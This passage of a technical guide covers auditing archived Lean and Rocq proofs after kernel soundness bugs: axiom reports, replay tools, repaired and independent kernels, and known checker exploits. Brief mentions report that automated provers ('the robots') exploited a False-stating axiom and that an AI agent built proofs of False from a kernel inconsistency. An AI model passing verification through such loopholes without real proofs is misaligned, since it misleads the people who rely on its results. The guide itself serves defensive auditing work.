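| A | a note that Coq accepted it in 2022 | not exposed, because 8.20 did not exist yet |
| B | source and terms, checked with 8.20.1, no nested mutual fixpoints | not exposed |
| C | source, checked with 9.0, one nested mutual fixpoint | exposed, so re-check it |
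| D | like C, but a newer revision builds with 9.2.0 | the archived revision is still exposed unless the proof is unchanged |
| E | a note that Rocq accepted it in 2025 | exposed, with nothing to re-check |

Project A would count as exposed to the related flaw that affects every version before 9.2.0, so checking for only one flaw at a time can miss exposure to another.

### What is missing, and why old projects stop building

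If only the source files survive, the auditor no longer has the proof terms that the old kernel accepted. Successfully rebuilding the source with a repaired version of the checker gives the theorem a newly checked proof, which is usually what its users need. It doesn't show whether the bug affected the old proof, because the rebuilt term may differ from the old one.

Compiled files preserve the terms but make repairs harder, and they may lack information that a proper check needs. The flaw in the field table above was of this kind, because Coq 8.2 to 8.4 left some universe constraints out of the files. An auditor also can't easily confirm that a `.vo` file came from a particular source by rebuilding it and comparing the bytes. Reproducible Builds, a project that tests whether repeated builds give identical files, lists several Coq packages that fail. Files from strangers are also risky, because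 until version 8.19 a specially crafted `.vo` file could crash Coq's separate checker or make it run an attacker's code.

If the archive has just the checker's verdict and not the proof, the auditor can rule out exposure to the bug only by the checker's version or the date of the check. If neither rules it out, someone has to prove the theorem again.

Surviving source code may not build, often for reasons unrelated to its proofs. Rocq 9.0 split and renamed the standard library and removed an old way of loading plugins, though it kept compatibility commands for projects written for Coq 8.20. Version 9.1 raised the minimum version of OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, and 9.2 removed a deprecated tactic and changed how others behave. A project can also stop building when a library it imports changes. For instance, MetaRocq's users had to edit their import lines after the library was renamed.

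Even maintained projects can fail to build under a new release. MPI-SWS's *Dune CI broken with Rocq 9.0.0* records a research library whose automatic build failed with that release because of a bug in a Rocq command-line tool. Lean 4.33.0 changed how strictly tactics compare types, so a tactic that used to apply a lemma may now fail. An option restores the old behaviour, which may let an auditor rebuild an older project under the repaired kernel without rewriting its proofs.

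A failed build is poor evidence of an affected proof, because the error may come from a missing library or a tactic that no longer works. The auditor has to check whether it came from the kernel instead. This is easier if the developers also fixed the old release series, because the project can then stay on the series it was written for. The critical-bugs list records many such fixes. For CVE-2026-72703, the advisories name only 9.2.0 as fixed, so a project written for 8.20 has to move to a newer version.

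### Where the archives are

For Lean, the obvious place to start is Mathlib, the community's mathematics library, which has more than 270,000 theorems. Its version history includes a file naming the exact Lean release used at each commit, so an auditor can work out which revisions used an affected release. Records outside Mathlib are less uniform. More than 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on Lean as of June 2026, according to Lean's figures. Reservoir, Lean's package index, can help an auditor find the public packages among them, but it doesn't list every repository that depends on Lean.

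Most of Rocq's public packages are in an archive for opam, the OCaml package manager. Each package declares a range of checker versions it accepts. A range such as "8.16 or later" doesn't show which version the author ran, so an auditor can rule out a package only if its range includes no affected versions.

The Archive of Formal Proofs collects developments for Isabelle, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition. Its maintainers update the entries for each new Isabelle release, so they normally re-run the whole current collection on a repaired release. Older snapshots must be handled separately, for the same reason as older copies of MetaRocq.

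Private repositories are the hardest to count. Lean's developers name Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users, and report more than 250,000 installations of the editor extension. Many of those installations probably belong to students, but some of the work is commercial and never becomes public. Outside auditors can't search that work, so its owners have to. A precise public statement of when the bug was present and which feature was involved helps them start.

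## What axiom reports can and cannot show

The quickest check to run on an exposed project is an axiom report. In Lean the command is `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name, and in Rocq it is `Print Assumptions`. This check can't find every affected proof, since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had an empty report. It does find some kinds, and which kinds it finds depends on how the tools build the report.

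### How the tools build the list

Both commands search a graph in which each node is a constant (a named declaration) and an arrow runs from each constant to every constant it mentions. They start at the theorem, follow the arrows, and collect the constants that have no definition or proof.

In an older version of Lean, one recursive function collects the axioms, using a set of visited names and a list of axioms found. When the function reaches a new name, it adds the name to the visited set, and also to the list if the constant it names is an axiom. It then does the same for the names in the constant's statement and proof. It skips names already in the visited set, so it goes through a shared lemma only once.

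Suppose that in the invented library of theorems about even and odd numbers, the author left `odd_sq` unfinished with a `sorry`, which uses the axiom `sorryAx`. Suppose also that `even_of_sq` uses `propext`, the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. `Even` is the definition of an even number. A report on `sqrt2` takes six steps if we leave out built-in constants such as the natural numbers.

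| Step | Constant visited | Constants it mentions | Axioms collected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sqrt2` | `Even`, `even_of_sq` | none |
| 2 | `Even` | none | none |
| 3 | `even_of_sq` | `Even`, `odd_sq`, `propext` | none |
| 4 | `odd_sq` | `Even`, `sorryAx` | none |
| 5 | `sorryAx` | none | `sorryAx` |
| 6 | `propext` | none | `sorryAx`, `propext` |

The report for `sqrt2` therefore lists `sorryAx` and `propext`, although the proof of `sqrt2` itself contains neither. `sqrt2` does not depend on `even_add`, even indirectly, so the tool never visits it, and a `sorry` there would not appear in this report.

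Rocq's version also reports definitions that the kernel accepted with a check switched off. In Coq 8.15, the source file *assumptions.ml* builds the graph, then searches it for these definitions and for constants without a body. Users can disable the termination check, the universe check, and the positivity check, which restricts how a data type may refer to itself. Rocq stores these settings with each definition, so the report can list them as assumptions. The 8.15 code follows the proof of each constant but, unlike Lean's, does not separately visit its statement.

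A Rocq module can hide its proofs behind an interface, and a theorem seen through the interface looks like an axiom. The reporting tool has to find the module's implementation to check whether a proof exists. When this lookup fails, the tool reports a proved theorem as an axiom, as in the 2018 Coq bug report *Print Assumptions spuriously reports axioms from module types defined in another file*.

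Isabelle's nearest equivalent is `thm_oracles`, which lists every oracle that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. An oracle is an outside procedure whose results the kernel accepts as theorems without deriving them. The command also shows unfinished proofs, because Isabelle treats `sorry` as an oracle. It does not list ordinary axioms, so an auditor has to look for those separately. Another command, `thm_deps`, lists the theorems that a proof used.

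HOL Light, another system in the LCF tradition, does not normally store proofs, so they cannot be searched for axioms. Its `axioms()` function returns every axiom added so far in the session. The standard system has three, so a fourth means someone added an axiom, but the list does not show which theorems rely on it.

### Unfinished proofs and trust in the compiler

An axiom report shows unproved assumptions that the editor does not. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean's blue check marks appear beside a theorem even if it depends on another theorem that contains a `sorry`. In that case, the report lists `sorryAx`, along with any axiom that the author declared.

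Lean's *Axioms* lists seven standard axioms. Mathematicians use three of them, and a fourth is `sorryAx`. The other three have almost no mathematical content and exist so that an axiom report can show when a proof trusts Lean's compiler.

A proof needs the compiler when it depends on a calculation too slow for the kernel. The tactic `native_decide` compiles such a calculation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer as an axiom. Lean's manual gives the example of adding the numbers from 0 to 1,000 to get 500,500. The kernel doesn't repeat the addition, so the theorem is only as reliable as the compiler and the runtime, the code that supports compiled programs while they run. The theorem also depends on any faster implementations that library authors have attached to the definitions used in the calculation, and Lean does not require a proof that these agree with the originals.

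The form of the entry depends on the Lean version. Up to 4.28.0, a proof by `native_decide` produced a general entry such as `Lean.ofReduceBool` or `Lean.trustCompiler`, which showed that the proof trusted the compiler but not what it trusted the compiler for. Since 4.29.0, each calculation has had its own axiom. In a sample report in *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026), `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` replaces the two general entries. The new name includes the theorem and the tactic, and clicking on it takes the user to the place in the source that created the axiom.

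This change helps auditors because they can print the new axiom's statement, which in the example is that the sum equals 500,500, and confirm it another way. They also need to know about the change, because reports from before and after it will differ even when the proof is the same.

### Why a kernel flaw leaves no trace

Now suppose a metaprogram fills the gap in `odd_sq` with an invalid proof term, and the kernel accepts it because a check is missing. At step 4 the tool finds `Even` and perhaps a few ordinary lemmas, but no `sorryAx`. The report for `sqrt2` lists only `propext`, as it might for a valid proof.

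The tool collects names without checking that the terms containing them are well typed. An ill-typed term can consist entirely of legitimate constants combined in a way the logic forbids, and no constant marks a missing check. In the Collatz proof, the malformed data type had a definition like any other, so the tool traversed it without finding an axiom.

Rocq's stored settings don't show whether a definition relied on a kernel flaw either. They record that a user switched off a check, but a kernel flaw is usually a check that the developers never wrote or wrote wrongly, so a definition accepted because of the flaw still counts as fully checked.

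### Reports that misled

The list can also omit things it should contain. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) showed that a short metaprogram could add a theorem to Lean's environment without sending it to the kernel. The theorem stated False, and the term Limperg stored as its proof did not prove anything. Kevin Buzzard ran `#print axioms` on a result that used this fake theorem, and Lean reported that the result did not depend on any axioms. The command did not list the fake theorem because it was labelled as a theorem and had a term stored as its proof.

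Three days later the developers released the replay tool lean4checker, which rejects the trick. Mario Carneiro did not consider the trick a soundness bug, since the kernel had never checked the proof. He also pointed out that a metaprogram could change what `#print axioms` does. If the proof's author might be dishonest, an auditor should not rely on an axiom report generated inside the author's project. A separate tool can collect the axioms from an export file instead.

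Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, reported a different omission that October. Lean's kernel ran compiled code whenever it met the function `Lean.reduceBool`, even if the proof never used `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the axiom meant to record trust in the compiler. The axiom report omitted `Lean.reduceBool` because it was not an axiom. Carneiro wrote a function that read a random byte and had the kernel evaluate the compiled function twice. About one time in four, the answers differed in the way he needed, and he had a proof of False with an empty axiom report.

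The developers made the function depend on a new axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, in version 4.2.0-rc2. The axiom originally stated False, which let anyone prove anything from it, and Carneiro soon noted that "the robots" had discovered this. The developers then changed the statement to True. The axiom doesn't stop compiled code from giving contradictory answers, but it makes the report show that a proof relied on compiled code. An empty report from before the axiom was added doesn't rule out trust in the compiler.

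Even when an axiom report includes the compiler's entry, it can omit other assumptions that the compiled calculation relies on. In *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, Wieser (2025) used a false axiom to justify a rule for rewriting compiled code, then used the rule in a calculation. The report listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not the false axiom. Kim Morrison suggested that Lean could warn about non-standard axioms in such rules but not about `sorry`. Wieser objected that an author could then hide a `sorry` in such a rule and make the theorem appear complete.

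Other tools that use Lean's function for collecting axioms can inherit its faults. In *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, Wieser (2025) asked for a way to forbid non-standard axioms, and another user offered a tool that did this. Thomas Zhu replied that the tool relied on that function, which returned an empty list for a known example involving `sorry`. Nobody in the discussion established why the list was empty.

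### Rocq's missing records

Rocq's report depends on settings stored with each definition, which can get lost. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a case involving functors, which are modules that take other modules as inputs. Rocq can copy a definition's body from the input module into the result instead of referring to the definition by name. The copy does not include the record that universe checking was off for the original. Rocq then reports that a theorem using the copy is "closed under the global context", meaning that it found no assumptions.

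Coq's critical-bugs list dates this flaw from version 8.6. A second entry covers universe checking being switched off while a functor is applied, which affects version 8.11 onwards and perhaps earlier versions. The developers rate both as a moderate risk for people who don't run `coqchk` and no risk for people who do, because `coqchk` rejects the files. They had already fixed a similar fault, in which the axiom report stopped listing disabled checks once a section of a file closed.

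CVE-2026-72714 is more serious because the kernel itself is in the wrong state. A user can switch off universe checking inside a module and expect it to come back on when the module ends. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) explains that the main setting comes back on, but the kernel's universe graph, which holds the constraints between universe levels, has a separate copy that stays off. The kernel therefore keeps accepting definitions that break the universe rules, which is enough to derive a contradiction through Hurkens' paradox. The resulting proof of False has an empty axiom report, and the command that displays the setting shows universe checking as enabled. Changing `Print Assumptions` alone would not fix this, because its code reads a stored setting that is wrong.

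The August 2026 records, which cover versions up to 9.2.0, list no fix for this flaw or the copying flaw. The auditor should check the critical-bugs list to see whether 9.3.0 is affected. Until a fix is confirmed, an empty report is weak evidence for any project that switches off universe checking or imports one that does.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

By contrast, the axiom report exposed Trail of Bits' nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used a faulty string function. For a one-byte slice at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. The proof obtained the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second by `native_decide`, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

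The report listed the three usual axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The fourth axiom's name shows that the proof relied on compiled code, and the auditor can then read what the axiom states. The name alone does not show that anything is wrong, because a legitimate proof by `native_decide` would have a similar entry.

The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, but the compiled code did not match the logical definition until a second fix five days later. An auditor working with development builds should end the exposure window at the second fix.

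### Using reports as a filter

If the flaw is in the compiler or runtime, an auditor can use axiom reports to find the proofs exposed to it across a whole archive. This works if the proof authors were honest and the Lean version is recent enough to record trust in the compiler.

| Entry in a Lean report | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, or only the three usual axioms | no recorded trust in the compiler | set the proof aside for a compiler flaw, but not for a kernel flaw |
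| `sorryAx` | an unfinished proof somewhere below | treat the theorem as unproved |
| `Lean.ofReduceBool` or `Lean.trustCompiler` | trust in the compiler, without details | find the calculation in the source |
| a name containing `_native` | one calculation by compiled code | read the axiom and confirm it another way |
| anything else | an assumption that someone declared | decide whether it is acceptable |

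Comparing each report with the three permitted axioms is safer than searching it for forbidden ones. Searching the source for `native_decide` is even less safe. Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, notes that Carneiro's random-byte proof called `Lean.reduceBool` directly, so a ban on particular tactics would have missed it.

The filter takes little compute because the tool doesn't have to check any proofs. For a large library, it can work out the list of axioms for each constant once and reuse it for every theorem that depends on that constant. Authors can also save the expected report in a source file with Lean's `#guard_msgs` command, so that the build fails if a later change adds an axiom. If an archive includes these saved reports, the auditor can compare them with a fresh run.

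For the string flaw, an auditor can narrow down the flagged proofs by checking whether each compiler axiom's statement depends on the faulty function. The auditor must also check any replacement code, since a compiled calculation can call the function even if the axiom's statement doesn't depend on it.

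## Re-checking archived proofs with the repaired kernel

An axiom report can miss an invalid proof that the kernel accepted because it lacked a check. To find such a proof, an auditor has to replay its stored declarations through a kernel that has the check. A replay tool from the project's original Lean version repeats the old kernel's mistakes, and an auditor who rebuilds the source with the newest version may be checking a different proof.

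### The steps of a replay

1. Recover what the archive holds, including the source, any compiled files, the exact checker version and the revisions of the imported libraries. Recording a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for each file makes it possible to show later that every check used the same copy. Some compiled files may be damaged. Before version 4.34.0, Lean could run out of disk space and leave a truncated file without reporting an error, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).
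2. If no usable compiled files survive, rebuild the source with the original checker version. Building runs the author's metaprograms, so it should happen in a sandbox, which limits the files a program can change and cuts it off from the network. If some compiled files did survive, comparing them with the rebuilt ones can show whether they came from this source. When MIT rebuilt a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in isolation, the result was identical byte for byte, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* reports.
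3. Write an export file with a tool such as `lean4export`, in a version that can read the project's compiled files.
4. Send every declaration in the export file to the repaired kernel, placing each one after the declarations it mentions.
5. Run the same export file through the old kernel and compare the two verdicts.

In step 4 the kernel starts with an empty environment, so it re-checks the imported libraries too. In the invented library about even and odd numbers, when the kernel rejects `odd_sq`, `even_of_sq` and `sqrt2` also fail because they depend on it. To check whether those two have other faults, the auditor can add the statement of `odd_sq` as a temporary axiom and re-check them. In this example, both pass. This works for a theorem because later proofs use only its statement, but it isn't reliable for a rejected definition or data type because later proofs may compute with it.

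Step 5 guards against faults in the export file or the tools.

| Old kernel | Repaired kernel | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | no sign of the repaired flaw |
| accepts | rejects | possible dependence on the flaw, so inspect the term |
| rejects | rejects | the export file is faulty, or differs from what the old kernel accepted |
| rejects | accepts | as above, or the old kernel had a limit that has since gone |

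Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* is an example of the second row. It is an export file of about 5,100 lines containing a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI generated with the company's internal models. The official kernel from Lean 4.28.0 accepts the file in 62 milliseconds, and the repaired official kernel rejects it in 53 milliseconds. Auditors can also use known bad proofs like this one to test their own setup, because a kernel that accepts the file is not the repaired one.

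### What each starting point still trusts

An auditor can start a replay from any of the three kinds of file, but each requires trusting something besides the repaired kernel.

| Starting point | What the auditor still trusts | What happens to the old proof |
|---|---|---|
| Source | the sandbox, while the author's code runs | the rebuilt terms may differ from the old ones |
| Compiled files | that every object in the files is well formed | the terms survive exactly as stored |
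| Export file | the exporter, and the program that reads its output | the terms survive, but not their layout in memory |

The difference between the last two rows mattered in January 2026, when *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, unrelated to the one by Trail of Bits. Its axiom report listed only `propext`. The replay tool lean4checker accepted the proof, as did SafeVerify, which compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement, but Comparator did not.

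The proof relied on data that a metaprogram had falsely labelled as a natural number and put into a declaration. Ordinary Lean code cannot build a natural number with that layout in memory. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic assumes the normal layout, and when applied to the mislabelled data, it returned true for two comparisons that can't both be true, which was enough to prove the theorem.

A compiled file stores objects as they are laid out in memory, so it preserved the forged number. SafeVerify and lean4checker loaded the file and ran the same arithmetic on the same malformed object. An export file stores numbers as digits, so `lean4export` wrote the forged number out as an ordinary one. When the kernel read that number back, one of the two comparisons was false, and the proof no longer type-checked.

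Henrik Böving, who explained comparator's design in the same discussion, thought natural numbers were a side issue. Lean maps a compiled file into memory and follows the pointers inside it without validating them, so an attacker could probably forge other objects too. When the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal, it relies on a hash code stored with each one, and a forged file could contain wrong codes.

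SafeVerify's maintainer published a fix within six hours. The tool was supposed to reject definitions marked `unsafe`, which the trick required, but it checked for them only after the replay, and Lean's replay function had already skipped them. The fixed version checks before the replay, which blocks Hanson's proof but doesn't address Böving's objection to loading any compiled files.

Exporting the proof turned the forged number into an ordinary one, so the kernel reported a false comparison. Only the compiled file still showed how the exploit worked, so an auditor should keep it as evidence even when checking the export.

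### lean4checker, comparator and coqchk

The tool lean4checker reads compiled files and replays them through Lean's kernel. With the `--fresh` option it also replays the imported libraries; without it, the auditor can check selected modules and assume the rest. The Lean Language Reference recommends running lean4checker routinely because it catches metaprograms that add unchecked theorems, as well as bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's state when it processes proofs in parallel. Its weaknesses in this kind of audit are that it trusts the compiled files and that it has to read those produced by the old version of Lean. The auditor will therefore normally run it with that version, which has the unrepaired kernel.

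Comparator handles most of the replay in one run. The auditor first writes a challenge file that states the theorem without its proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds the challenge and the archived proof in a sandbox and exports both. It then checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement matches in both exports, which catches an archived theorem with the right name but altered definitions. It also checks that the proof uses only axioms the auditor has permitted. Finally, it replays the whole archived export through Lean's kernel, and optionally through the independent kernel nanoda.

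The sandbox lets the build read the whole file system but write only to the project's build directory and to `/dev`, the folder for hardware devices. The auditor must not have compiled the archived proof on the same machine before, because the proof's metaprograms could have altered the challenge file. If compiled files survive, comparator can use them instead of running the build, which helps when the source no longer builds. It still exports them before the kernel checks anything.

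Comparator's instructions require the export tool, but not comparator itself, to be compatible with the project's Lean version. An auditor can presumably build comparator with the latest Lean and use it on an older project, after testing the combination on a known bad proof.

If a proof relies on compiled code for a calculation, neither tool can repeat that calculation. Comparator rejects such a proof unless the auditor permits the corresponding axiom.

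Like lean4checker, Rocq's `coqchk` is a separate program that loads compiled files and type-checks their contents without running the author's tactics or plugins. It also checks the libraries those files import, except any the auditor tells it to trust, and can list the assumptions it finds. It shares much of its type-checking code with the main kernel, so both can have the same flaw. This is why Rocq's critical-bugs list has a separate field for the affected `coqchk` versions.

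### Old files and new kernels

Each compiled `.vo` file carries a version number, and `coqchk` rejects a file from another release. Export files are less tied to a version. Lean 4.29.1 produced the Arena's test file, and kernels from both before and after that version could read it. However, the kernel has special rules for a few basic declarations, such as arithmetic on natural numbers, and an old export contains the old library's form of them. A new kernel whose rules require a different form may reject the file for that reason alone.

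If there is no export file, as is usual for Rocq projects, an auditor can either port the project, editing its source until it builds with a repaired release, or backport the fix to the old checker.

Porting a proof changes what the auditor set out to examine. Until August 2026, for example, Lean's type of floating-point numbers had no logical content, so hardly anything was provable about particular values. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes how that release gave the type a mathematical definition. Version 4.34.0 then redefined "and", "or" and "not" for truth values so that the kernel could compute them faster. A ported theorem about floating-point numbers may read exactly as before, but it rests on different definitions and has a newly built proof, so accepting the new proof doesn't show that the archived proof is valid.

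Backporting the kernel repair to the old release leaves the elaborator, libraries and compiled files unchanged, so the re-check tests the old proof. Lean's developers backported the repair for the Collatz flaw to the 4.32 series, which let projects on 4.32.1 take it without moving to 4.33. VulnCheck lists no repaired release for any earlier series, so a project on 4.28 would need a private backport. An auditor could likewise add the repair for CVE-2026-72703 to Coq 8.20 and rebuild `coqchk`.

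A private backport produces a kernel that nobody else has tested. The repair may depend on earlier repairs or other code changes made since the old release. Before trusting the kernel, the auditor should confirm that it rejects known exploits of the flaw and still accepts a large valid library.

For Lean, exporting the proof with the old tools and checking the export with the newest kernel usually avoids having to backport the fix or port the proof. For Rocq, I would backport the fix to the old kernel to learn whether the old proof was affected, and port the proof to the new version if people only need a theorem they can rely on.

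### Sorting the rejections

The repaired kernel may reject a proof because the proof depended on the flaw, because the repair is stricter than the logic requires, because the kernel hit a resource limit, or because something unrelated changed between versions. Auditors can save time by first ruling out the explanations that are quickest to check.

1. Find the earliest rejected declaration, since later failures may only follow from it.
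2. Check that the error came from the kernel. Lean marks such errors with "(kernel)". During a port, even these can be harmless, because both 4.33.0 and 4.34.0 fixed tactics that sometimes built proofs the kernel rejected.
3. If the error concerns depth, size or time, raise the limit and try again.
4. Run the same export file through kernels from before and after each repair, to find the change that causes the rejection.
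5. Find the rule that the term breaks, then see whether the theorem survives when the declaration is rewritten to obey it.

Two recent changes to Lean can produce rejections of the third kind. Since version 4.33.0 (#13956), a setting called `maxRecDepth` has limited how deeply the kernel's type-checking can nest. Previously the limit depended on the machine's stack memory, so the same proof could pass on one computer and fail on another. Version 4.33.1 (#14849) capped the size of any natural number in the kernel at 128 MB, enough for more than 300 million decimal digits, to stop a short proof from making the kernel compute an enormous number.

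Users can raise both limits, the second through the variable `LEAN_NAT_MAX_SIZE`. If the proof then passes, the rejection was a false alarm. Checkers other than the official kernel have limits too. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that five of the 175,187 modules in the Riemann proof hit a step limit in the checker lean4lean and passed when Andrew Sutherland of MIT raised it.

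Lean's kernel uses a library called GMP for arithmetic on very large numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) warns that bugs in GMP versions before 6.3.0 can make Lean's results wrong in corner cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used GMP 6.1.2 until version 4.33.1. A proof that passes only with a raised number limit is worth checking again with a kernel that doesn't use GMP.

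An unfinished replay does not mean that the kernel has rejected the proof. For example, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the official kernel was still checking the full export of the Riemann proof on 22 November, after several other checkers had accepted it.

The repair in #14582, also in 4.33.1, may be stricter than the logic requires. A data type's parameter must stay the same wherever the type's definition refers to the type itself. Suppose the definition of `T n` has a field that mentions `T (n+1)`, but only as the input to a function that ignores its input and returns the type of natural numbers. The field then simplifies to a natural number. The old kernel could simplify the field before checking the parameter, which removed `T (n+1)`, but the new kernel rejects the whole declaration.

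In this example the irregular reference doesn't affect what the field contains, so the rejection alone doesn't show that any theorem about `T` lacks a valid proof. The auditor can change the field's type to the natural numbers and re-check everything that uses `T`. Such cases should be rare because Lean's elaborator already enforced the rule, so only a declaration that a metaprogram sent directly to the kernel can break it.

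A repair to equality checking, #14806, could cause a subtler false alarm. The old kernel grouped terms it had found equal, so after matching a with b and b with c, it could accept a = c even though a direct comparison might have failed. Selsam reported that this made the kernel's results depend on the order of its earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent used the inconsistency to construct two proofs of False. The repaired kernel records only the pairs it has compared. But equality is transitive under Lean's written rules, so a valid proof that needs a = c could still fail.

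If none of these explanations fits, the proof probably contains a term that breaks a rule. In the Collatz proof, the auditor would have found an argument of the wrong type inside a data type, which changing the limits could not fix.

### When acceptance is misleading

The repaired kernel can also accept an affected proof if the repair is incomplete. Lean's developers nearly released an incomplete repair in August 2026.

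Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must not let anyone extract data from a proof. If one proof of P held the value `true` and another held `false`, extracting the two values would show that `true` equals `false`. The kernel therefore checks whether a value is a proof before taking a field out of it.

The function `is_prop` did part of this work by simplifying a term's type and checking whether the result was exactly `Prop`, the universe of propositions. Sometimes the simplification got stuck on an expression that was not recognisably a universe. `is_prop` then returned false, and the kernel allowed the extraction, even though it had treated the same thing as a proposition elsewhere. With #14807, the kernel rejects the term when this happens.

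The first repair, #14807, missed a copy of the faulty test in `inductive.h`, part of the kernel's code for data types. The copy sat beside a comment that the code should use `is_prop`. A second change, #14843, repaired it. A replay with a development build from between the two changes, or with a private backport of #14807 alone, could have accepted a proof that exploited the copy. No stable release had only the first change, because both shipped in 4.33.1. The notes for that release mention no exploit that relied on the copy alone.

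An auditor should test a repaired kernel against every known variant of an exploit, because testing against only one might not reveal such a gap. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a proof of False that needed both the faulty `is_prop` and the old grouping of equal terms. Repairing the grouping alone would have blocked that proof, but not another variant in the Arena that performs the same extraction without the grouping. The test with the two verdicts described earlier extracts no field at all, so a stricter check on field extraction wouldn't have stopped it.

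### Repeating the replay after later fixes

Replaying a proof can rule out reliance on a kernel flaw only if the kernel used for the replay no longer has that flaw. The summer 2026 releases show how quickly a replay result can go out of date. The table covers flaws that could mislead a replay from an export file.

| Kernel used for the replay | Released | Flaws still present |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | the Collatz flaw and all those below |
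| 4.32.2 | 28 July | universe levels (#14613) and all those below |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | grouped equalities (#14806), `is_prop` (#14807, #14843), reference counts (#14838) |
| 4.33.1 | 21 August | none that the notes for 4.34.0 add |

The reference-count flaw was in Lean's runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object. An attacker could overflow the count to corrupt memory and get a proof of False, but only on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. An audit therefore has to run the repaired kernel on a runtime that has also been fixed.

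An auditor who replayed an archive on each of these release dates would have replayed it four times in 30 days. Each of the first three replays would have used a kernel with a flaw that the next release fixed. The three soundness fixes in the 4.34.0 release notes were already in 4.33.1, so they don't require another replay.

An auditor should replay the archive after every later soundness fix that could affect it. The newest run normally replaces the earlier ones, because a new kernel keeps the old repairs. An auditor who has saved the export files can repeat the check by running the new kernel on them and comparing verdicts. The record of each run should include the file hashes, the exact kernel build, the GMP version and any limits the auditor raised. The replay tool may also need updating, since Lean 4.34.0 renamed the function that such tools call and kept the old name only as a deprecated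 alias.

An auditor can skip a run if nothing in the archive was exposed to the new flaw. This is practical for a flaw in a rare feature, such as nested data types, but not for one in the kernel's equality checks, which almost every proof uses. The Lean Language Reference notes that the three August flaws need deliberately constructed input. An auditor can therefore leave an archive of honest human work until the next convenient replay, but should run unreviewed machine-generated proofs through the new kernel as soon as it is released.

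## Re-checking with independent kernels

Replaying proofs through a repaired kernel can find only those that relied on a flaw that has already been fixed. If the repaired kernel still lacks some other check, it will accept a proof that exploits the gap. An independent kernel, written separately for the same logic, may have that check. When it rejects a proof that the official kernel accepts, the auditor has reason to look for a flaw that has not yet been reported.

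An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have flagged the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture three days before anyone reported the flaw in Lean's kernel.

Independent kernels also have flaws, but these do less harm in this kind of audit. Every archived proof has already passed the official kernel, so a flaw in the second kernel matters only if it makes that kernel accept a proof the official one should have rejected.

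### The kernels available for Lean

In *Kernel Arena Update* (February 2026), Breitner counted five checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena and called three of them serious and complete: the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. By late November the Arena was running 36 entries on the same files. The largest valid file is a 112-million-line export of the whole Mathlib library (Lean Kernel Arena, *Test "mathlib"*).

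| Kernel | Language | Ancestry | Processor time for Mathlib | Invalid test proofs accepted, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| official, 4.35.0 | C++ | the reference kernel | 33.7 min | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | rewrite of an earlier Rust kernel | 16.0 min | 0 |
| nanobruijn | Rust | fork of nanoda | 13.1 min | 0 |
| kiota | Rust | new code | 36.8 min | 0 (declined 2) |
| lean4lean | Lean | derived from the official kernel | 40.3 min | 0 |
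| lean-inductive-models | Lean | Breitner's translation-based checker | 36.0 min | 0 |
| nano-lean | Rust | unknown | 1.1 min | 0 |
| rpylean | Python | unknown | 1.6 min | 4 |

The Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions a program executes, so they don't show the benefit of running several threads. In June 2026, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, a fork of nanoda called sonanoda took 16.9 minutes by this measure but 6.3 minutes of elapsed time.

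Nanoda dates back to August 2020, when its author Chris Bailey, writing as Chris B (2020), described in a forum post a rewrite of an existing Rust version of Lean's kernel. He had changed how it manages memory and found it three to four times as fast as the other checkers. Nanoda's code is separate from the official C++ code, though the older Rust kernel may have followed the official one in places.

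Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, partly so that people could prove theorems about it. It was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel in Carneiro's measurements, and the Arena's current figure for Mathlib is at the fast end of that range.

Several newer kernels are variations on nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a fork that changes how terms represent variables, while sonanoda skips some comparisons between the types of proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes kiota as "Not a nanoda fork". Kiota computes some properties of data types instead of relying on the export file for them.

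Speed is a poor reason to choose a kernel for an audit. Rpylean checks Mathlib in about a twentieth of the official kernel's time, but Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"* lists four invalid proofs that rpylean accepted. Auditors have little need to save time, since running the official kernel, nanoda and lean-inductive-models over all of Mathlib would together take about 86 minutes of processor time.

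The 36 entries include fewer than 36 independent kernels. The official kernel appears twice, as a stable release and a nightly build. Kefir and kefir-wasm come from the same revision of the same code, as do metalean-slow and metalean-fast. Other entries are in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly, which suggests that language models may have written some of them. Kernels written by the same model could contain the same mistakes about Lean's rules even if they share no code.

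### Running a second kernel on an archive

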